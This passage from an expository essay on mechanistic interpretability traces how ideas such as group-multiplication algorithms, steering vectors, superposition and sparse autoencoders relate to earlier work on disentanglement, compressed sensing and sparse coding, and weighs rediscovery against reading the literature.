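Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations in which combining any two gives another in the set. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards also form a group, because one shuffle followed by another is equivalent to a single shuffle. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda asked whether networks that learn to combine shuffles use a general version of the clock algorithm.

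They proposed that the network represents each shuffle a by a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. The network then scores each possible answer c by

trace(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)),

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c. The score is highest when c is the right answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the formula reduces to the cosine above. The paper found the expected matrices in the networks' weights and supported the explanation by removing parts of the networks. It was not independent of the earlier work on addition, since Chan and Nanda had written both papers and the new one says that its techniques were "heavily inspired" by the old.

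*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Dashiell Stander and colleagues, December 2023) gave a different explanation of networks trained on shuffles of five and six cards. A coset is a class of operations that have something in common. For example, sorting the 120 shuffles of five cards by where they send the top card gives five cosets of 24. If one shuffle moves the top card to third place, and the next moves the third card to the bottom, then together they move the top card to the bottom. These two facts alone narrow the answer from 120 shuffles to 24. A network can combine several such sortings to find the exact answer without multiplying matrices.

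Both explanations could look right because they predict much of the same evidence. Any pattern of weights that depends only on an operation's coset is a sum of entries from the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues were looking for. Finding those matrices in the weights is therefore about as likely under either explanation, so it barely changes the odds between them. Repeating the test on a hundred more networks would not have helped much.

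A 2024 paper by Wilson Wu and colleagues, *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, partly reconciled the two explanations. It described structure in the networks that both teams had missed, and applied a stricter test of completeness by turning the new explanation into a mathematical proof that a given network would be accurate. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on shuffles of five cards, and checking it took a third of the time needed to try every input. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. The new explanation was probably incomplete as well, since the proof could not guarantee 95% accuracy for more than half the networks.

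Stander and colleagues compared their findings directly with those of the earlier paper. A team that had never seen that paper might have published the coset algorithm as the answer to a new question, and readers might have taken years to notice that the two accounts conflicted.

### Where steering vectors came from

The later team to work on steering vectors seems to have had the idea before it knew of the earlier work. In May 2022 Nishant Subramani, Nivedita Suresh and Matthew Peters published *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They used gradient descent, a method of repeated small improvements, to search for a vector that would make GPT-2, a small language model, produce a chosen sentence when added to its activations. They left the model's weights unchanged, and the search nearly always succeeded. They also subtracted the average vector for negative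 restaurant and business reviews from the average for positive ones, and used the difference to change the sentiment of other reviews.

Alexander Turner and colleagues published *Activation Addition* in August 2023. Their method needs no search. They run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtract one set of activations from the other, and add a multiple of the difference while the model continues a new text:

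new activation = old activation + c × (activation for "Love" − activation for "Hate").

The number c sets the strength of the effect. With a suitable value, a text that began with hatred could continue affectionately.

The August paper shows that Turner's team knew about the earlier approach by then. Its abstract says that past work "learned these steering vectors" and presents not having to learn them as the new method's advantage. The only evidence about what Turner knew in January 2023, when Turner had the idea, is Turner's apparent belief that it was new to language models. Most likely, Turner had the idea independently, and the team then searched the literature, acknowledged the earlier work, and kept the name "steering vector".

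The two papers complement each other as evidence. A vector with hundreds of adjustable numbers can be fitted to many targets, so using one to make the model produce a chosen sentence is weak evidence about how the model normally represents anything. Large probes had raised a similar worry. Turner and colleagues did not fit their vectors to any output, so their success cannot have come from that flexibility. However, both teams used models from the GPT-2 family, so their agreement is weaker evidence about other language models.

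Turner's team could have provided the same evidence after reading the 2022 paper, as long as it still took its vectors from pairs of prompts. It is harder to say whether the team would have done so. Knowing that a search worked, it might have tried to improve the search, or it might have looked for a shortcut to avoid the work of searching. The August paper presents its method as that kind of shortcut.

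### Rediscovery and planned replication

In a planned replication, researchers name an earlier claim, say how they will test it and report the result either way. A success gives the same kind of evidence as a rediscovery, but others will also notice a failure. In the example above, a failed replication would multiply the odds by 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, and lower the reader's probability from 0.63 to the original 0.3. If a team that doesn't know about the earlier claim looks for the same effect and doesn't find it, the team has no claim to contradict and usually nothing to publish.

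Unreported failures also make a successful rediscovery weaker evidence. Suppose an effect is not real and ten unconnected teams look for it, each with a 20% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. If the effect is real, at least one team will almost certainly report it. Learning that some team has rediscovered the effect therefore multiplies the odds that it is real by only about 1.1, whereas a positive result from a single test announced in advance would multiply them by 4. Readers need to know how many teams tried to confirm an effect, just as Merton had argued for solutions to hard problems.

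A replication can still be poor evidence if it copies the original too closely. Running the same code on the same network tests for little besides typing errors. Rediscoverers choose their own methods, so they often avoid this problem, but only by luck. The work on multiplication shows that separate teams may still choose the same standard tool.

Gromov's paper combines some of the strengths of both. The blog post it cites had argued that grokking requires regularisation, meaning pressure against complicated solutions, such as a penalty on large weights. Gromov listed this claim among earlier findings, then reported networks that grokked without regularisation. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without it in their transformers, so the requirement seems to depend on the kind of network or how researchers train it.

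## When a new name or framing does real work: superposition and disentanglement

Repeating an idea can also help when the second version is put differently, because people do not see every consequence of what they already know. The reader who defended reframing against Casper relied on this argument, and its standard example comes from physics. Isaac Newton described motion in terms of forces. In the eighteenth century Joseph-Louis Lagrange restated the theory in terms of energy. To find how a pendulum swings by Newton's method, one has to account for the pull of the rod as well as gravity. Lagrange's method needs only the angle θ, its rate of change θ̇, and the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, L. The rule

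d/dt(∂L/∂θ̇) = ∂L/∂θ

then gives the same equation of motion without mentioning the rod's pull. For a pendulum this only saves effort. But physicists later proved that every continuous symmetry of a system described in this way implies a conserved quantity, such as momentum or energy, and they carried L over into quantum mechanics, where forces are a poor starting point. Both steps would have been much harder from Newton's version, although the two versions make the same predictions about pendulums.

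Casper replied that reframing is certainly productive sometimes, but that this does not make it reliably good or give any reason to think it had helped in the cases under discussion. Casper thought the alignment community's work on superposition had caused confusion and insularity. Another commenter distinguished harmful isolation from the normal scientific practice of several groups working in their own terms.

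The physics example is also limited because Lagrange knew Newton's mechanics thoroughly, which neither side mentioned. It shows what an informed person can gain by reformulating a theory, but it is not evidence that being uninformed helps.

### Entanglement, polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron, one of the units in a network's layers, is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so some features have to share neurons. Casper argued that both terms renamed what other researchers had long called entanglement, and pointed to three earlier works. In 1989 Simon Thorpe compared ways a group of neurons could represent coloured shapes. In 2012 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called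 for representations that "disentangle the factors of variation" in data. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues reported that the different senses of an ambiguous word lie in "linear superposition" within its word vector.

The word "superposition" is older than that. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, trace a formal definition to Paul Smolensky in 1990. By that definition, a network uses superposition if its activation for two things together is the sum of its activations for each:

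activation(elephant and pink ball) = activation(elephant) + activation(pink ball).

Whether the newer terms only rename "entanglement" depends on how the terms are defined. Researchers on disentanglement assume that a few independent factors z₁, z₂, … generate the data. In pictures of a square, these might be the square's position and size. A disentangled representation has one number that changes only with position and another that changes only with size. If the two numbers were instead "position plus size" and "position minus size", the representation would be entangled. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) note in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the field has no single accepted formal definition, but most proposed definitions share this intuition.

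Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, assume that each feature i has a strength xᵢ and a direction Wᵢ, and that an activation h with m entries is the sum

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ.

Superposition in their sense means that n is greater than m, so the directions can't all be perpendicular. Smolensky's definition requires only the addition.

Suppose a network has two neurons and represents two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each neuron responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic and the representation is entangled. But there is no superposition, because there are only two features for two dimensions and their directions are perpendicular. A linear probe with either direction as its weights recovers that feature exactly, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own coordinate. If the network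 also represented a third feature with these two neurons, no rotation could give all three features their own coordinates.

"Polysemantic" is close to a new name for "entangled", applied to one neuron at a time. "Superposition" refers to one possible cause of entanglement, and a network can be entangled without it.

By 2022, Elhage and colleagues were openly reframing an older idea. They wrote that "feature superposition isn't a novel idea" and discussed its relation to disentanglement, neuroscience and compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. They had come to the idea from polysemantic neurons, and their references don't show how much of the older work they knew when the Circuits articles proposed the hypothesis in 2020.

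The next year, Olah (2023) returned to Thorpe's examples in *Distributed Representations*. A network representing four shapes in four colours, sixteen combinations in all, could use sixteen neurons, one for each combination. It could also use eight, one for each shape and each colour, or four, with a different on-off pattern for each combination, since 2⁴ = 16. Neuroscientists usually placed such codes on a single scale from "local" to "distributed", but Olah argued that the eight-neuron and four-neuron codes save neurons in different ways. The eight-neuron code combines independent features, which Olah called composition, while the four-neuron code uses superposition. With the eight-neuron code, a neuron in the next layer can detect anything red by giving weight to a single input, while with the four-neuron code, a weighted sum cannot pick out most colours or shapes. Olah disclaimed any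 novelty, thought it quite possible that someone had already drawn the distinction, and asked readers for references.

### Five features in two dimensions

The standard picture of superposition is a pentagon. Draw five arrows of length 1 from the centre of a circle, 72 degrees apart, and let each stand for a feature. Each arrow also supplies the weights for reading off its feature's strength. Neighbouring arrows overlap by cos 72° = 0.31, and arrows two steps apart by cos 144° = −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the five readings are

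1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31.

The correct answer is 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. ReLU removes the two negative errors. Subtracting a constant from every reading removes the other errors but also weakens the true reading, so the network can lengthen the arrows to compensate. Making them 1.2 times as long and subtracting 0.45 gives the correct answer. However, weaker signals then come out too low, so a feature with strength 0.5 reads as 0.28.

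The scheme can fail badly when two features are present. Suppose features 1 and 3 both have strength 1. Their arrows partly cancel, and what remains points along the arrow for feature 2. With the longer arrows and the subtraction, the readings are

0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0.

The network has lost both of the features that were present and reported one that was absent.

This matters more when features often occur together. If each of the five is independently present on 10% of inputs, two or more occur together on only 8% of inputs, but that rises to 81% if each is present half the time. The pentagon is useful only when features are sparse, meaning each is usually absent.

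### What the toy models added to compressed sensing

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether networks would find such arrangements by themselves. Each of their inputs was a list of n features. A feature was zero with probability S, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezed the list x into m numbers, h = Wx, and tried to reconstruct it as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Training adjusted the weights W and offsets b to reduce the squared errors (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², each multiplied by an importance Iᵢ. Without the ReLU, such a network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, as earlier theory had established. With the ReLU, the result depended on how sparse the features were. Given five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were common. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged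 in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

A simpler case shows where the change comes from. Let the network store two features in a single number. It can drop the second feature, or point the two in opposite directions, so that one makes the number positive and the other makes it negative. Write p for the chance that a feature is present and I for the importance of the second feature relative to the first. If the offsets are zero, the average losses are

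dropping the second feature: I × p/3

opposite directions: (1 + I) × p²/6.

Dropping a feature causes error whenever that feature occurs. Sharing the number causes error only when both features occur, so the expected error scales with p², where p is the probability that each feature occurs, and falls much faster as features become rare. When the second feature is less important, sharing is better if p is below 2I/(1 + I), where I is the second feature's importance relative to the first. If it is a tenth as important, the threshold is 0.18.

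If these are the only options, the best weights jump at the threshold. Elhage and colleagues called this a phase change, like water freezing, and saw a similar pattern in trained networks. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI worked from a draft and reproduced some of the main results with their own code. But when Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, he found that some of the transitions are gradual. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood also reported that the boundaries look quite different when the network uses a rule other than ReLU.

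Much of this followed from compressed sensing. Mathematicians had shown that one can recover a list of n entries, at most k of them nonzero, from m measurements if m is at least a constant times k log(n/k). Elhage and colleagues used results of this kind to bound how much superposition is possible. If each feature is present with probability p, then k is about pn, and the number of features per dimension can't exceed a constant times 1/(p log(1/p)). Without the constant, this is about 4 features per dimension at p = 0.1, 22 at p = 0.01 and 145 at p = 0.001. Anyone who knew this mathematics in 2006 could have said that rare features can share dimensions, and that more can fit per dimension the rarer they are.

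The theory of compressed sensing could not have shown that ordinary training would produce such an arrangement. In compressed sensing, an engineer normally chooses the measurements and runs a powerful search to recover each list. The toy network has to learn its own measurements and recover the list in one simple step. It can also drop unimportant features to recover the others more accurately, whereas the usual goal in compressed sensing is to recover the whole list.

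Compressed sensing explains how to store a list of values and recover it, but a network also has to compute with what it stores. Elhage and colleagues also studied computation in their toy models, training a network with 40 neurons to calculate the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were common, each neuron handled one feature and the network ignored the rest. When the features were very rare, every neuron handled several.

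All of these experiments used invented data with known features. They showed that superposition can happen and when it benefits the model. Elhage and colleagues thought it probably occurred in real networks too, but were much less sure that the pentagons and other shapes did.

### An impossibility theorem from disentanglement

Locatello and colleagues had meanwhile reached a discouraging result about disentanglement. They proved that no method is guaranteed to recover the factors behind a dataset from the data alone, without further assumptions.

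Two independent factors that follow bell curves with equal spread form a round cloud of points when plotted against each other. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees leaves it looking the same, but each new axis mixes both factors. A method that sees only data generated from the cloud therefore can't tell which axes are the real ones. The same problem arises for independent factors with other smooth distributions, because one can stretch each factor separately until it follows a bell curve, rotate, and then undo the stretching. The theorem states that whenever there are at least two such factors, infinitely many functions mix them completely while leaving their distribution unchanged.

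This also partly restated older work. Locatello and colleagues point out that statisticians had obtained similar results in 1999 for a related problem, nonlinear independent component analysis. They say their main new contribution is an explicit construction of factors that are completely entangled with the original ones.

Locatello and colleagues also tested existing methods by training more than 12,000 models, combining six methods, six settings for each method, 50 random starting points and seven sets of images. The settings and the random start seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify those models without labels for the true factors. They also did not find that better-separated factors let later systems learn from fewer examples.

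Whether the theorem carries over to superposition depends on the assumptions, and researchers on superposition make two strong ones: features combine by addition, and most features are absent most of the time. If two features are rarely present together, most of the points lie along two straight lines, one for each feature, and the lines are visible in a plot of the data. A rotation would move these lines, so it no longer leaves the data unchanged. The functions in the theorem avoid this problem by bending the space, which is not possible if features only add. The theorem also covers only factors with smooth distributions, which the toy features lack because they are often exactly zero.

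So the theorem does not rule out finding features in superposition. Locatello and colleagues themselves wrote that structure in real data might make disentanglement possible in practice. They repeated the point in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) and asked researchers to make their assumptions explicit.

Klindt and colleagues try to do that for sparse features. They start from a proof that a network trained to classify its inputs recovers the underlying factors, up to a linear transformation, if the data have a suitable structure. They then use compressed sensing and sparse coding to argue that one can separate the factors, up to their order and scale, if they are sparse enough. However, the proof assumes that the network has as many dimensions as there are factors. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes superposition, so their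 argument has a gap in the most important case.

The difficulty of choosing between models does carry over. Nobody has a list of a large language model's true features to check a proposed set against. Researchers use substitute measures, such as the interpretability scores that turned out to be nearly as high for random networks.

Elhage and colleagues could have used this literature more. They suggested that superposition may be a major reason why disentanglement is difficult, but they did not mention the theorem in their discussion of disentanglement. It had appeared almost four years earlier, and it gives a reason for the difficulty that applies even when a model has enough dimensions. Locatello and colleagues' models had ten dimensions for images built from a handful of factors, so a shortage of dimensions cannot explain why the models failed. This is a small example of the harm Casper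 had in mind. Researchers who think of their subject as superposition may not look for theorems about disentanglement.

### Telling reframing from renaming

A new formulation is a reframing, and not just a new name, if it led to a prediction, experiment or method that the old one had not. One way to check is to translate a claim into the older vocabulary and see whether any meaning is lost. "This neuron is polysemantic" can be translated as "this coordinate is entangled" with no loss of meaning, so "polysemanticity" is mostly a new name, though it drew attention to individual neurons.

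"Superposition" does better. Elhage and colleagues predicted that neurons should mix more features as the features become rarer. This prediction can't be restated in terms of entanglement, because the definition of entanglement doesn't relate it to rarity. They also found early signs of a link with adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. When the directions that represent features overlap, small changes to many features can add up to a large error in the measured value of another.

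*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested this link in toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Making the features sparser increased superposition, so the experimenters could control the amount of superposition and measure how easily small changes to the input misled the network. They found that superposition and robustness affected each other in these networks. An experimenter who knew only that a network was entangled would not have known to vary sparsity.

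The case is weaker on methods. Elhage and colleagues proposed searching a trained network for more feature directions than it has dimensions, and called this "a relatively standard *sparse coding* problem". The new framing gave people a reason to apply an existing method to large language models, which led to sparse autoencoders.

How original superposition looks also depends on which older idea one compares it with. It looks less original next to compressed sensing than next to entanglement, because the bounds were already known and only the behaviour of trained networks was new. A fair test has to use the closest predecessor, which may not be the one critics name.

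A formulation can pass this test and still be wrong about the cases that inspired it. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the original polysemantic neurons, found in the image network InceptionV1. Cammarata had helped write the Circuits articles that proposed this explanation. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had seemed interpretable. When Cammarata used improved architectures, without changing the network's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons cannot have been the main problem if the same number was enough after the change.

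Evidence from language models is similar. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, report that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output, whereas earlier researchers had mostly looked at what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. One neuron was active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it adds the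 word "John" in both cases.

The question is still open. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or word fragment to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so a large model has far more neurons to interpret even if each one is clear. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks something like superposition occurs in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results, but not in the neurons. The toy models allow for this because Elhage and colleagues defined superposition for any set of activations.

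If Cammarata is right, the superposition framing did harm because it led many researchers to believe they had to untangle a network with a second model before they could study it. Some of them might otherwise have spent those years looking at neurons directly. Calling the problem "entanglement" might not have prevented this, because entangled coordinates also seem to need untangling. The superposition claim was at least specific enough for Cammarata to test by changing the architecture while keeping the number of neurons fixed.

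## How dictionary learning was scaled from word vectors to large language models

Elhage and colleagues could call the search for features a standard problem because neuroscientists had worked on it since the 1990s. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field published a paper in *Nature* on why cells in the brain's first visual area respond to short edges at particular angles. They looked for a set of small images from which they could rebuild patches of natural photographs, using only a few for each patch. The set that worked best consisted mostly of short edges, much like those the cells respond to.

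The method, sparse coding, works on any data that comes as lists of numbers. A dictionary holds entries d₁, d₂, …, each as long as a data point. Sparse coding describes a data point x by the weights a₁, a₂, … that minimise

‖x − (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the numbers in x and those in the weighted sum of entries. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which adds λ for every unit of weight. Olshausen and Field tried several penalties. The sum of absolute values, known as the L1 penalty, later became the usual choice.

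Suppose the dictionary has the entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the data point is (3, 4), and λ is 1. The table compares four sets of weights.

| Weights | Reconstruction | Error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 3, 4, 0 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 0, 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

Two of the descriptions are exact, and the L1 penalty is smaller for the one that uses a single entry. The last row has the lowest possible total of error and penalty. Its weight is slightly below 5 because that small reduction lowers the penalty more than it raises the error. The L1 penalty therefore makes features look weaker than they are.

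Researchers learn the dictionary itself by alternating between finding the best weights for a batch of data with the entries fixed, and adjusting the entries to reduce the error with the weights fixed. They also have to limit the entries' length. If the third entry were (6, 8), a weight of 0.5 would rebuild (3, 4) exactly with a penalty of only 0.5, and even longer entries would bring the penalty close to zero.

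The dictionary in the example is "overcomplete", meaning it has more entries than dimensions. Olshausen and Field studied this case in 1997, and it is the one that matters for superposition.

### Dictionaries for language

Researchers in natural language processing applied dictionary learning to word vectors. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Manaal Faruqui and colleagues used sparse coding with an L1 penalty to turn each ordinary word vector into a longer one that was mostly zeros. A second version also made the entries binary, so each one marked a property as present or absent.

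Sanjeev Arora and colleagues then used sparse coding to separate the senses of ambiguous words. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "apple", whose vector contains a fruit component with a weight of 0.16, a phones and computing component with a weight of 0.22, smaller components for desserts and living things, and a large remainder.

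A word vector is the same wherever the word occurs, so the vector for "apple" has to combine the fruit and the company. A transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, computes a new activation for each occurrence. Yun and three co-authors, including Olshausen and Yann LeCun (then at Facebook), applied sparse coding to those activations more than a year before alignment researchers did.

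Yun et al. (2021) wanted to get around a limitation of probing, which can only confirm a property that somebody has already thought of. They studied BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google whose activations have 768 entries. Since each layer adds to a running total, they expected features from early layers to persist in later ones, so they learned one dictionary for all the layers. For each batch of 200 activations, they ran up to 1,000 steps of a search for the best weights on the dictionary's features, then updated the dictionary once. They repeated this 200,000 times, which took about two days on a single consumer graphics card.

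One dictionary entry responded to "left" in the sense of "departed". In the input layer it was equally active for every use of the word, but by the fourth layer it was much more active for the verb. A classifier that used only this entry's activity identified the verb slightly better than a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech (96.5 against 96.3 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms). Another entry responded to unit conversions in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of the 200 passages that activated it most in the sixth layer contained such a conversion, but 95.5% of those in the tenth layer did. A third entry, active in the later layers, responded to almost any repetitive text.

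Yun and colleagues also wrote sentences to test their descriptions. An entry for strings of adjectives scored 9.5 on the passage that had activated it most, 9.2 when they substituted similar adjectives, 8.2 with negative ones, and 0 on an unrelated sentence. But they selected the entries they presented, and they did not change the activations to see whether the model used those entries. It is also unclear whether their dictionary was overcomplete. They describe overcomplete dictionaries as typical for the method, but Bricken and colleagues later called Yun's dictionary undercomplete.

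### How a sparse autoencoder works

Finding the best weights is slow because every activation needs its own search. A sparse autoencoder replaces that search with one quick calculation. Sparse autoencoders were already familiar from work on images. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) traces the version with an L1 penalty to Adam Coates and Andrew Ng in 2011, and notes that early sparse autoencoders found features such as edges.

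Bricken and colleagues used the following form. The encoder turns an activation x into feature strengths f:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c).

The decoder turns those strengths back into an approximate activation:

x̂ = Wf + b.

The columns of W are the dictionary entries, with their length fixed at 1, and b and c are offsets. Training adjusts the weights and offsets together to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

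which is essentially the sparse coding objective again. ReLU never gives a negative number, so absolute values are unnecessary.

The encoder is the difficult part. If the dictionary entries from the earlier example are used as the encoder weights, without offsets, the three features' readings for the point (3, 4) are 3, 4 and 5, and the decoder returns (6, 8), twice the right answer. A search would have avoided this, because once the third entry has accounted for the whole point, nothing is left for the other two. An encoder computes all the readings at once, so its weights have to allow for overlaps in advance. For example, changing the first feature's encoder weights from (1, 0) to (1, −0.75) reduces its reading for (3, 4) to zero but leaves its reading for (1, 0) at 1.

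Bricken and colleagues found this kind of adjustment in trained autoencoders. Features with similar dictionary entries had encoder weights that pointed further apart, which kept one feature from activating another. They described the encoder as a linear approximation to stronger sparse coding algorithms.

The approximation saves a great deal of time. Yun and colleagues processed about 40 million activations, counting repeats, in two days. By 2023 a small team could train an autoencoder on up to 50 million activations, for one to three passes, in under an hour on one graphics card. The encoder explains only part of this speedup, because the newer card was several times faster and the set-ups also differed. Still, at Yun and colleagues' speed, the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used would have taken more than a year to process on the older card.

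### From a toy dataset to GPT-4

Alignment researchers came to dictionary learning through superposition. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published a preliminary report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a synthetic dataset with twice as many features as dimensions. They were slightly surprised that it found the actual features rather than another set that reconstructed the data equally well.

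They then tried a small six-layer language model, with unclear results. Dictionaries of different sizes often contained different features, which had not happened with the invented data. Sharkey later suspected that they had trained these autoencoders too briefly, and regretted including a very tentative estimate that the model had over 100,000 features in 256 dimensions, because many readers took it too seriously.

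Over the next year and a half, four papers took the method from small models to commercial ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), by a team working mostly outside the large companies, appeared in September 2023. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published their paper less than a month later. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to one of Anthropic's commercial models, and in June, OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to GPT-4.

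| Paper | Network | Features in the dictionary | A main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia, 70 and 410 million parameters | 1,024 in the main comparison | More interpretable than four alternatives, except in late layers |
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer with 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 | 4,096 features kept 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction |
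| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | About 1, 4 and 34 million | At least 65% of variance explained |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | Regular scaling with dictionary size and sparsity |

Cunningham and colleagues compared their features with single entries of the activation, random directions and the directions from two standard statistical methods. They scored each feature by how well an automated description of it predicted its activity. The autoencoder's features scored much higher in early layers, but this advantage had nearly disappeared by the last layer. Their dictionaries also lost information. Replacing the activations in one layer of the smaller model with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between.

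Bricken and colleagues had a team member rate features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 out of 14 for samples of feature activity and 0 for neurons. They also found that larger dictionaries divided features more finely. With 512 features, the autoencoder had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. With 4,096 it had three, including one for base64 that decoded to readable text, which nobody on the team had thought to look for.

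Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary was 256 times the size of Anthropic's largest from the previous October. They chose its training schedule with scaling laws, equations fitted to smaller runs that predict how the loss falls as computing power increases. Some features responded to the same idea in several languages and in pictures, even though the autoencoder was trained only on text. The best-known one responded to the Golden Gate Bridge.

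The number of usable features grew more slowly than the dictionary. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million word fragments, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. That leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live features, so the largest dictionary had about 11 times as many live features as the smallest, though it was 32 times as large.

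Gao and colleagues reduced this waste with a k-sparse autoencoder, which Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had introduced in 2013. Its encoder keeps the k largest readings and sets the others to zero, so it needs no L1 penalty. In the example above, with readings of 3, 4 and 5 and k = 1, it keeps the 5 and rebuilds (3, 4) exactly, without the shrinkage that the penalty causes. The researcher also sets the number of active features directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it. With this method and some changes to training, Gao and colleagues report few dead features even in their largest dictionaries. They trained the GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion word fragments.

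### What the teams had read

The papers' references and some personal histories are fairly good evidence that the alignment researchers knew they were reviving an older method. Conjecture's report cites Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper when it introduces sparse coding, and points to a textbook proof that an L1 penalty can recover the true features. Cunningham and colleagues call their task "equivalent to the well-known problem of sparse dictionary learning". Bricken and colleagues write that their decomposition "is not new", and Templeton and colleagues call dictionary learning a standard method.

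Anthropic also had a direct personal connection to Olshausen through Trenton Bricken. Bricken's CV lists a stay at Olshausen's Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience in Berkeley (separate from Redwood Research, the AI safety group) from September 2022 to January 2023, then a move to Anthropic to work on "disentangling superposition using sparse coding". During that stay, Bricken commented on a draft of Conjecture's report. Bricken and Olshausen were also co-authors of *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, and the Anthropic paper acknowledges Olshausen's feedback. According to its statement of contributions, Bricken was the first on the team to implement sparse autoencoders and argue for them.

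It is less clear how early they knew of the work on language. Conjecture's report mentions neither the papers on word vectors nor Yun and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues cite Yun and colleagues as a similar approach, but cite nothing on sparse word vectors. Bricken and colleagues cite the whole line of work, including Faruqui, Arora, Yun and SPINE, the 2017 method that Christopher Potts thinks has had too little credit. The citation is only one sentence, so Potts can still reasonably complain about emphasis, but not that the paper left SPINE out. But references published in October 2023 don't show what the team had read when it began. The team made the connection to neuroscience from the start, but may have found the work on word vectors only when it wrote up its results.

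This gap probably did little harm. Conjecture's researchers could have learned from Yun and colleagues that sparse coding finds recognisable features in a real transformer, and from SPINE that an autoencoder can replace the search. They might then have spent less time on invented data. But the invented data was useful because it was the only setting in which they knew the right answer. Their report also came out only three months after Elhage and colleagues' paper.

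Alignment researchers also missed a chance to borrow an existing design. SPINE adapted the k-sparse autoencoder, so NLP researchers had been using that design on word vectors for more than six years when Gao and colleagues applied it to GPT-4. Conjecture, Cunningham and colleagues, and Bricken and colleagues all used an L1 penalty instead and had to search for a good value of its weight, λ. Bricken and colleagues cite the paper by Makhzani and Frey that introduced the k-sparse autoencoder, but as work on disentanglement. They evidently knew of the design and did not adopt it, so reading more would not necessarily have helped.

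Anthropic is less careful about credit in its publicity than in its papers. Its information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding* says that its team "pioneered the use of" dictionary learning to study AI models. That claim is fair for large commercial models, but not for language models in general.

### Would it have happened anyway?

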